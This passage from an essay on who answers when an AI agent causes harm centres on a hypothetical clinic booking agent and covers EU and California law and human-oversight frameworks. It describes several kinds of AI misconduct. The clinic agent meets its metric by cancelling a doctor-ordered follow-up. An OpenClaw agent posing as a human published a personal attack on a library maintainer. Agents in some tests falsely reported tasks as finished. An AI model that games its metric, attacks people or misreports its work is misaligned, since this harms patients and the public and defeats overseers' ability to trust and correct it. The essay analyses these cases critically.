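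The clinic's agent probably falls outside most of these obligations. Annex III does not clearly cover managing a private clinic's bookings, although it might cover a public health service that used an agent to decide who receives care. Appointment software is also not normally a medical device.

SB 53 is narrower still. TensorFeed reports that it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning disasters on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is an example. The company that sold the clinic its agent is probably too small for these duties. The company that supplied the underlying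 language model may be large enough, but its framework does not have to mention missed follow-ups.

### What the clinic owes

The clinic chose the agent's task, permissions and supervisor, although it did not build the agent. It told the agent to reduce missed appointments. A cancelled appointment cannot be missed, so the agent could improve the clinic's figures by cancelling. Cancelling would not have helped if the clinic had asked for more patients to be seen on time. Managers often choose whichever number is easiest to count, so the instruction does not prove that they were callous, but it does reflect on them.

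The clinic should be able to justify each of these choices, including why the agent treated a doctor-ordered follow-up like a routine check-up. It should also be able to justify the supervisor's workload. Article 14 of the AI Act sets rules on human oversight of high-risk systems.

Whether the clinic is to blame depends on how carefully it made those choices. A careful clinic asks the developer what the agent does when patients don't reply, tries the agent on a few appointments, and reviews its cancellations before letting it manage all of them. If the clinic in version 3 asked what happens when patients don't reply and the developer lied, the clinic has an excuse. If it never asked, it may share the blame, though the developer knew more.

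The patient also needs to know that there is someone she can question, so the clinic should tell her that software is writing to her and give her the name and number of a person who can help. Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. But it does not require the message to name anyone who will answer for it.

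Air Canada tried to avoid answering by blaming its chatbot. In rejecting that argument, the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether a fixed page or a chatbot supplied it. It then asked the usual questions about a careless statement:

1. Did the airline owe its customer a duty of care?
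2. Was the statement misleading?
3. Had the airline failed to take reasonable care to make it accurate?
4. Did Moffatt reasonably rely on it, and did he lose money as a result?

The tribunal answered yes to all of them. Air Canada's best argument was that another page of its website stated the rule correctly. But it did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. It also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The ruling was about a lack of care, but the airline's failure to explain these points made its case much weaker.

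The case suggests that a clinic cannot treat a cancellation by its own agent as someone else's act. It does not settle version 1, because Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's published rule, which made carelessness easy to infer, and because other courts need not follow a small-claims tribunal.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right covers most of the systems listed in Annex III. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

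The tribunal's reasoning about Air Canada suggests that if an agent cancels an appointment by itself, in the clinic's name and using permissions the clinic granted, the cancellation is the clinic's decision. A deployer's lawyers might make the weaker argument that the deployer made no decision because the agent acted by itself.

It makes sense to put this duty on the deployer, because that is the party the affected person knows. But the deployer can explain the system's role only if the developer has told it enough. The right also does not cover the developer's test results or its reasons for releasing the system. A patient who wanted those would have to sue the developer or rely on its moral duty to answer.

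### When nobody can find the deployer

Moffatt knew which company to sue. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the same year as the paper in which there was at first nobody to ask. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program, proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him.

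The agent had a blog and accounts on GitHub and X under an identity that could pass for human. OpenClaw's default template encourages this with the words "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". For more than a week nobody could identify the person running the agent. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mainly in discussions that linked to its blog rather than to his account of events.

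The operator could not say why the agent had written the attack. But an operator in that position can still explain what they told the agent to do, why they let it publish without approval, and why they gave nobody a way to reach them.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know when people cannot achieve public accountability for AI "regardless of effort". They coded 315 passages from 15 academic papers and 248 passages from interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 of them technical, 7 legal and 7 concerned with AI's social side. They identified 20 themes in nine categories. They then turned each theme into a question, applied the questions to OpenClaw, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. The examples in the table apply their categories to the clinic.

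| Category | What goes wrong | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads across teams, suppliers and sub-agents | The clinic, the developer and the model's supplier all point to one another |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue or punish the party in question | The patient's complaint names only the agent |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or staff do not know them | Nobody knows whether the agent is high-risk |
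| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can understand the system or trace its output to a cause | Engineers cannot say why it treats silence as consent |
| Moral incapacity | The system cannot understand blame or learn from punishment | The agent apologises and carries on cancelling |
| Temporal rationalization | The system is too fast to oversee, or knowledge of it fades | The engineer who understood the agent has left |
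| Accountability displacement | People shift responsibility to others or to the AI | The contract tells the clinic to check everything |
| Ideological rationalization | People describe AI as inevitable or beyond control | A manager says that no one can govern such systems |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Speed and profit come first | The launch date outranks the safety test |

The figure of 17 out of 20 is weak evidence about ordinary deployments, since the researchers chose OpenClaw partly because of the matplotlib incident. "Regardless of effort" also sounds bleaker than they mean. They argue that no effort will succeed under the current arrangement of people, systems and institutions, but they accept that people can change it. Whoever wrote OpenClaw's template could have written a different one, and the operator could have left an address.

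Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, place more weight on such choices. They argue that "ethics sinks", structures in which responsibility disappears, result from decisions by the people who design the technology and the institution using it. They want any institutional design that allows an ethics sink to count as evidently negligent. "Negligent" may be harsh for a hobbyist who kept a free program's default settings, but it seems right for a clinic that left patients nobody to call. It would be at fault for making itself unreachable even if nobody could have foreseen what its agent did.

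Nguyen and colleagues list disclaimers, terms of service and design choices among the ways people deflect blame. OpenClaw's licence, for example, disclaims liability throughout a chain that includes the program's developers, plugin developers and the people who run it. A disclaimer may change who has to pay, but it does not change what its author knew or valued, or cancel a moral duty to give reasons.

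A warning can properly shift some responsibility to customers if it tells them something they can act on. For example, a clinic warned that "this agent cancels appointments when patients do not reply" could switch that function off. A clause stating that "the customer must review every action" does not properly shift responsibility if the developer sells the agent as a way to avoid that review, because the product makes the review almost impossible to do. An agent's design can also misplace responsibility. If the agent has a human name, apologises warmly and offers no way to reach a person, people are likely to direct their complaints at the agent.

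### What a log can contribute

An identifier would have shortened the maintainer's search. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues considered identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and logs of what agents do. An identifier need not make the operator's name public, because a platform such as GitHub could keep the name private and pass complaints on to the operator.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a much stricter log for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Their system works roughly as follows:

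1. Every message carries its author's digital signature and cites the earlier messages it responds to. A recorder seals the log at intervals, so nobody can change it unnoticed.
2. After a harm, the system sets aside messages whose effects never reached the outcome.
3. It works out which of the remaining messages, and which required messages that nobody sent, made a difference to the outcome.
4. It re-runs the episode without the supposed cause to check that the harm becomes less likely.
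5. It reports what duties each participant had, whether they breached any, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted.

Each participant also gets a grade between 0 and 1. The grade is 1 divided by the number of messages that the test has to change or hold fixed to show that the participant made a difference. If changing one message would have prevented the harm, its sender gets 1. If two commands were each enough to cause the harm, both have to change, so each sender gets ½. At the clinic, the agent would get 1 for the cancellation. The supervisor would also get 1 for not stopping it, if they had a registered duty to do so and were able to. Unlike the shares in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem, these grades do not have to add up to 1.

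In tests on teams of language models doing school mathematics, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was about a third of that of AI judges. In a set of incidents modelled on real robot accidents, the judges always named someone responsible for genuine accidents, but Audita assigned no blame for them, which is encouraging for anyone worried about scapegoats.

Du and Chen intend these verdicts to inform human judgment, not replace it. Audita can find breaches only of duties that someone registered in advance. If nobody had told the clinic's agent to phone before cancelling, Audita would find no breach, even if there should have been such a rule. Exact re-runs require fixed model weights and settings, so Audita can give only a statistical estimate for a model that another company hosts.

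It also cannot detect influences outside the log. A log of the agent's actions would show a few messages, no reply and a cancellation in both versions 1 and 3. The log in version 2 would differ because it would contain an alert that the supervisor dismissed. Versions 1 and 3 differ in a test that the developer ran before the clinic switched the agent on, so an investigator needs the developer's records to tell them apart.

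A log can show what happened and whose account contradicts the record, provided that someone keeps it long enough. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, which would have been long enough for the clinic's patient. But a log does not justify the actions it records, so if the clinic sends her only a log, she still has to ask the clinic for its reasons.

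### Who should answer first

In version 1 the clinic should answer first, because the patient knows it and it took on her care and decided what the agent could do. Without waiting to be asked, it should tell her that an AI agent cancelled her appointment and explain why the clinic had allowed this. It should then get the developer's account of the tests and pass it on to her, because a sick person should not have to track down a software company. The developer should also warn the other clinics that use the agent, since their patients face the same risk.

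Speaking first does not mean taking the blame, so this order also eases Kiener's worry about singling people out when many are answerable.

In version 3 the clinic should still contact the patient first, but the developer has far more to answer for. Its duty began before the release, when it owed every clinic a warning about silence. Once it hears of the cancellation, it should disclose the test result without waiting to be asked, because nobody outside the company knows the result exists. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would currently require it to tell the patient. Until the developer has shown its test records to the clinic or an outside investigator, the clinic should not tell her that nobody could have known, even if it believes this, because she would have no reason to doubt it.

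## What human overseers would owe

The clinic can also tell the patient that a member of staff was supervising the agent. The agent took 600 actions in an eight-hour shift, so the supervisor had 48 seconds for each, without breaks. Telephoning a patient who has not replied might take four minutes, the time available for five actions. Nobody can check everything properly at that rate, so the supervisor has to choose. If 20 of the day's actions are cancellations, a supervisor who checks only those can spend 24 minutes on each, but leaves the other 580 actions unchecked.

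In version 1, the supervisor took due care and is not to blame. The patient can still ask the supervisor how they chose what to check and, if they saw this cancellation, why they let it stand. The managers would have to explain why there was only one supervisor.

In version 2 the supervisor dismissed an alert unread. Reading an alert takes a few seconds, so the number of actions does not by itself excuse the supervisor. It matters more how often the clinic's alerts were important. If the agent sent three a day and all of them concerned patients at risk, dismissing one unread was careless. If it sent 200 a day, only two of them mattered, and the managers had ignored complaints about this, the supervisor had learned the habit from the job. The supervisor owes the patient an answer in both cases, but in the second a truthful answer would largely excuse the supervisor.

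Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more systematic test. They think that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a difference to what the system does or to its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the risk and about how to reduce it.
- **Self-control:** they can decide what to do and carry it out, which includes keeping their attention on the job.
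- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility. They use the term "pseudo-options" for options that give an overseer no causal power, such as a broken stop button or a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections.

The supervisor in version 2 could have restored the appointment, and would have known from the alert that they needed to. Self-control is more doubtful, because few people can stay attentive through 600 similar actions a day. But dismissing an alert is an action, unlike letting one's mind wander, so the supervisor is probably at least somewhat to blame.

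### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over it. The operator then protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing its cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a clogging problem. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

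Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot handed over control, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. But under the certification rules, an autopilot was working correctly as long as it gave the pilots a specified time to take over, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

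Elish does not claim that these operators did nothing wrong. Her concept covers two injustices, which call for different remedies. People may blame an operator who was not at fault, as would happen to the supervisor in version 1. Or they may blame an operator who was at fault and overlook the people who arranged the work, as happened to the safety driver in Tempe and could happen to the supervisor in version 2. In version 2, questioning the managers would correct the second injustice, but excusing the supervisor would not.

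Operators do not always take the blame. After the Therac-25 overdoses, it fell on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry, and that the machine's operators had little way of knowing anything was wrong. Experimental results are also mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites one study where people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human driver both made mistakes, and another where they blamed automated drivers more. Still, the habit of blaming operators could easily spread to health care. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends a medicine the patient should not take, and the blame goes to the nurse whose job is now to catch its errors.

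### Protection or exposure

Separating answerability from blame should help such people. A supervisor could then explain that they checked only the cancellations of patients over 70, because there was no time for the rest, without admitting fault. The patient would also learn from the explanation whom to ask next. Anyone who had asked the operators at Three Mile Island for their reasons before blaming them would have learned about the control room.

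But a firm could use the distinction against its staff. It could appoint a "responsible person" for each agent, assure that person that they will only have to explain, and then leave them to face patients and journalists alone. Kiener's strict answerability makes this easier, because under it a person can owe an answer without having done anything wrong. Someone who regularly has to explain harms they could not prevent will start to look guilty, and their explanations may end up in a disciplinary file.

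Firms already have reasons to put a person in this position. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is named for the practice of describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it look safe, without saying what the human does. It quotes Green's warning that oversight policies allow public agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". It also notes that some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A clinic that adds a reviewer who approves everything might therefore weaken its patients' rights and gain someone to blame.

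The best protection is to have people answer only for their own decisions and the duties they took on, so the clinic cannot make the supervisor answer for its managers' decisions. If the supervisor says, "I read what I could, and you should ask whoever thought one person could do this," that may be a complete answer, and the clinic must then have that manager answer. If the clinic disciplines the supervisor for saying so, it can no longer claim that it was only asking for an explanation.

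### Feeling responsible for a crash

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether overseers still feel responsible when software narrows their choices. Each of their 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone that flew itself. In each video, an alarm signalled a problem, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving some participants all six to choose from and others only four, two or one. The correct action was always still available, except in the last video, when every action led to a crash.

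Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. Those with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly from each other. Only the single option improved accuracy. Participants who had it could reject it, but that would not have saved the drone. Across all groups, people rejected every option in less than 2 per cent of decisions.

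The study measured only how responsible people felt. Someone who agreed with the statement might have meant that they caused the crash, that they should explain it, or that they were to blame. The participants probably had no experience of such work, no real drone crashed, and the questionnaire did not ask about the company that used the drone.

The last round suggests that how responsible people feel is a poor guide to how responsible they are. No available option would have prevented that crash, yet participants with several options felt more responsible than those with one. (Some may have been thinking of earlier crashes.) If so, a designer could make overseers feel responsible by adding a second button that makes no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, which they think should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight. The supervisor at the clinic can approve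 or reject each action, but that choice means little without time to find out which is right.

### Setting the rules beforehand

So far the supervisor has only reacted to what the agent does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that people can do this effectively when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and notes that close supervision can defeat the purpose of using an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that if an agent asks a person only after doing something irreversible, "the interaction is notification rather than control". At the clinic, an alert gives the supervisor control only until another patient takes the appointment.

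*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that overseers do much of their work before the agent starts and after it has acted. In its example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already full. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision. She cares a great deal about supervising them and would never have approved this, but she could have checked any single refusal without noticing the pattern.

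She should therefore begin by writing what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. In it she states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision to a person. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did, looks for patterns across many actions, and revises the agenda.

At the clinic, an agenda might set the aim of seeing more patients on time, forbid the agent to cancel an appointment a doctor has asked for, note that silence may mean a patient is ill, and require a person to telephone anyone who is due back and does not reply. A monthly inspection could list patients who lost an appointment and never got another, which would be a better use of the supervisor's time than 48-second checks. In version 1, we stipulated that nobody could have foreseen the need for the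 rule about silence, so inspection would have helped later patients more than this one.

The proposal builds on meaningful human control, especially its requirement that a system track people's reasons. Baum and colleagues borrow a distinction between proximal and distal reasons from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who use the example of a self-driving car. The car may respond perfectly to proximal reasons, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, but still go too fast for its driver's distal reason, a plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Human secretaries pick up distal reasons from colleagues and conversation, but an agent may not, so the overseer has to write them down.

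Baum and colleagues then connect this kind of control with strict moral answerability:

1. People have a duty, because of their roles, to guard against the harms their activities may cause.
2. The agenda sets out what the overseer's role requires.
3. For someone who delegates work to an agent, guarding against harm consists in writing, monitoring and revising the agenda.
4. So overseeing the agent in this way is fulfilling the duty, and the overseer must answer if a harm of the relevant type occurs anyway.

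Shoemaker would object that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, which nobody has when a harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that the opportunity can come earlier, when a person can still take precautions against that type of harm. This reply shows that a careful overseer did respond to the reasons against harming people. But Smith could accept that and say that the overseer answers for the precautions, which nobody had denied. The reply does not settle whether the overseer also answers for the harm.

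### Who answers for which failure

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this kind of oversight can fail. The examples apply them to the clinic.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example at the clinic | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | Nobody wrote a rule for appointments that a doctor had asked for | The overseer |
| Translation | The system cannot turn the agenda into something the agent can follow | The settings do not distinguish follow-ups from routine check-ups | The developer |
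| Compliance | The agent does not act on the agenda | The agent has the rule and cancels anyway | The developer |
| Inspection | Nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda | No one reads the monthly list, or the logs are unreadable | The overseer, or the developer if the system prevents inspection |

If none of these happens and the agent still causes harm, the overseer answers without being at fault.

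The table can help an investigator, but someone other than the person listed in it may have caused the failure. In version 3, the clinic may have had no rule about silence because the developer had hidden the test result. The missing rule looks like a specification failure, for which the overseer answers. The overseer has a good excuse, but the patient will learn why the rule was missing only if somebody also questions the developer. Version 2 is closest to an inspection failure, although the supervisor ignored a warning while the agent was working rather than skipping a later review.

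It is also unclear who "the overseer" is at the clinic. The head of the research group decides what her agent is for, writes its rules and inspects its work. At the clinic, managers chose the goal and the permissions, and the supervisor only reviews the results. Baum and colleagues say their analysis does not yet cover cases where several people share oversight or an institution is in charge. Until someone extends it, the clinic should not assume that "overseer" in the table means the supervisor. If a rule is missing, whoever had the authority to write it should answer for that.

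### Does this close the gap?

Baum and colleagues claim that strict answerability closes the responsibility gap, meaning that someone owes an account of every harm that falls within the overseer's role. They do not claim that someone is always to blame, and they treat compensation as a separate question. Their claim therefore holds only if people can owe answers for harm without being at fault, which Smith denies, and it would not satisfy someone who thinks that version 1 calls for a culprit. Even if someone does owe an answer, the patient may not get one.

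Baum and colleagues raise a worry of their own about moral luck, meaning luck that affects how people judge someone morally. Two overseers may write equally careful agendas, but one may face a case that hers does not cover. People could then treat her bad luck as a fault by calling her agenda inadequate. They reply that she must answer however the cases turn out, and that whether she is to blame depends on whether she has a justification or an excuse.

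That is right in principle but will be hard to apply. After the patient's diagnosis, a rule about silence looks so obvious that people will struggle to believe careful staff didn't think of it. A written agenda makes this worse because everyone can see the missing line, but dated drafts also help the overseer by showing what they knew and considered. An investigator could ask staff at other clinics to write an agenda without telling them what happened. If none include the rule, its absence is weak evidence of carelessness.

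Baum and colleagues also worry about the illusion of control. Agendas and inspection reports can make a clinic look as if it controls its agent even if nobody reads them. The researchers admit that their framework helps people recognise this "oversight theatre" but does not prevent it. They say that going through the motions does not fulfil the overseer's duty, and that the overseer remains answerable whether or not anyone performed the formal steps.

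This last point could create a new moral crumple zone. Suppose the clinic's managers hand the supervisor a finished agenda to sign and give them no time for inspections. Making the supervisor answer for that agenda would close the gap, but unfairly to the supervisor. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers and regulators may constrain what an overseer can write. The supervisor should answer only for signing and for the parts they could have changed, and the managers should answer for the rest.

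Baum and colleagues do not think present agents clearly meet the technical conditions for their proposal. They mention tests in which agents reported that they had finished a task when the system's records showed they had not, so an overseer who inspects only the agent's own reports may miss the failure. They conclude that deployers should wait if a high-risk agent needs this kind of oversight and its makers cannot yet provide it. A clinic that cannot oversee an agent properly may therefore owe the patient an explanation of why it used the agent at all.

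### What Article 14 requires

The text of the EU's AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers may build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

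- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or stop it safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

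Under the amended Article 113, these duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest and probably do not cover the clinic's agent, but they are still a reasonable standard to compare the clinic with. The supervisor could override the agent but could hardly monitor it, because the clinic gave them 600 actions a day to oversee. Article 14 sets no limit on how many actions one person may oversee. A stop button also does not help much when the problem is one wrong cancellation among hundreds of correct actions.

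Article 14 gives duties to developers and abilities to overseers. It does not make overseers liable for missing something, but people may still blame them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports Fink's warning that overseers could become a "liability sponge" for failures they cannot realistically prevent. A developer might also treat the overseer as a reason to leave out other safeguards that the overseer needs to do the job.

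According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a leaked draft of the Act required arrangements that would let overseers decline to use a system or its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The Commission's official proposal dropped this requirement. The final Act requires deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, but neither Article 14 nor the Commission's text of Article 26 protects overseers from negative consequences if they refuse.

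### What an overseer needs first

An overseer needs time, information, authority and the power to refuse before others can fairly hold them responsible for an agent's work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They say an organisation has to provide time, resources and clear responsibilities, among other things.

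What a lapse shows about a supervisor depends on how much time they had. Dismissing an alert suggests that they do not care much about patients if they had an hour free and spent it on their phone, but if they were working through 200 alerts, it mainly shows that they were busy. A clinic can find out how much time people need by planting wrong cancellations among the real actions and measuring how many the supervisor catches at different workloads. If they catch nine out of ten at 100 actions a day but two out of ten at 600, the clinic cannot fairly blame them for the ones they miss at 600.

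**Information** matters most for answerability. A supervisor who sees only "appointment cancelled" has not decided that the patient could wait and cannot explain why she could. They need to see that a doctor ordered the appointment and that the patient never replied. The developer also has to tell the clinic about known failures, and the clinic has to tell the supervisor. Otherwise the supervisor can explain only how they used the information they had.

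An overseer's **authority** limits which decisions they answer for. A supervisor who can reverse a cancellation answers for reversing it or letting it stand. One who can also change the agent's rules also answers for whether they change them. One who can only report to a manager answers for whether they report, and the manager answers for what happens next. Gaube and colleagues likewise divide oversight among people who correct individual outputs, people who watch for patterns and redesign the system, and people who enforce rules and contracts.

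**The power to refuse** matters most for blame. If the clinic blames a supervisor for accepting 600 actions a day because the supervisor, like Levy's unskilled doctor, knew what the job required, it assumes the supervisor had a reasonable opportunity to refuse. A new employee who would have lost the job by objecting had much less opportunity than a senior nurse whose objections the managers usually accept.

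In return, overseers who have these things should check the most dangerous actions first, read the alerts, stop the agent when something looks seriously wrong, and explain their choices to people who have been harmed. Overseers who lack them should still tell the managers that they cannot do the job as it stands, unless speaking up would require a greater sacrifice than anyone could reasonably ask. They should not mark an action as reviewed if they have not looked at it, because the clinic may later show that mark to the patient as proof that someone reviewed it.
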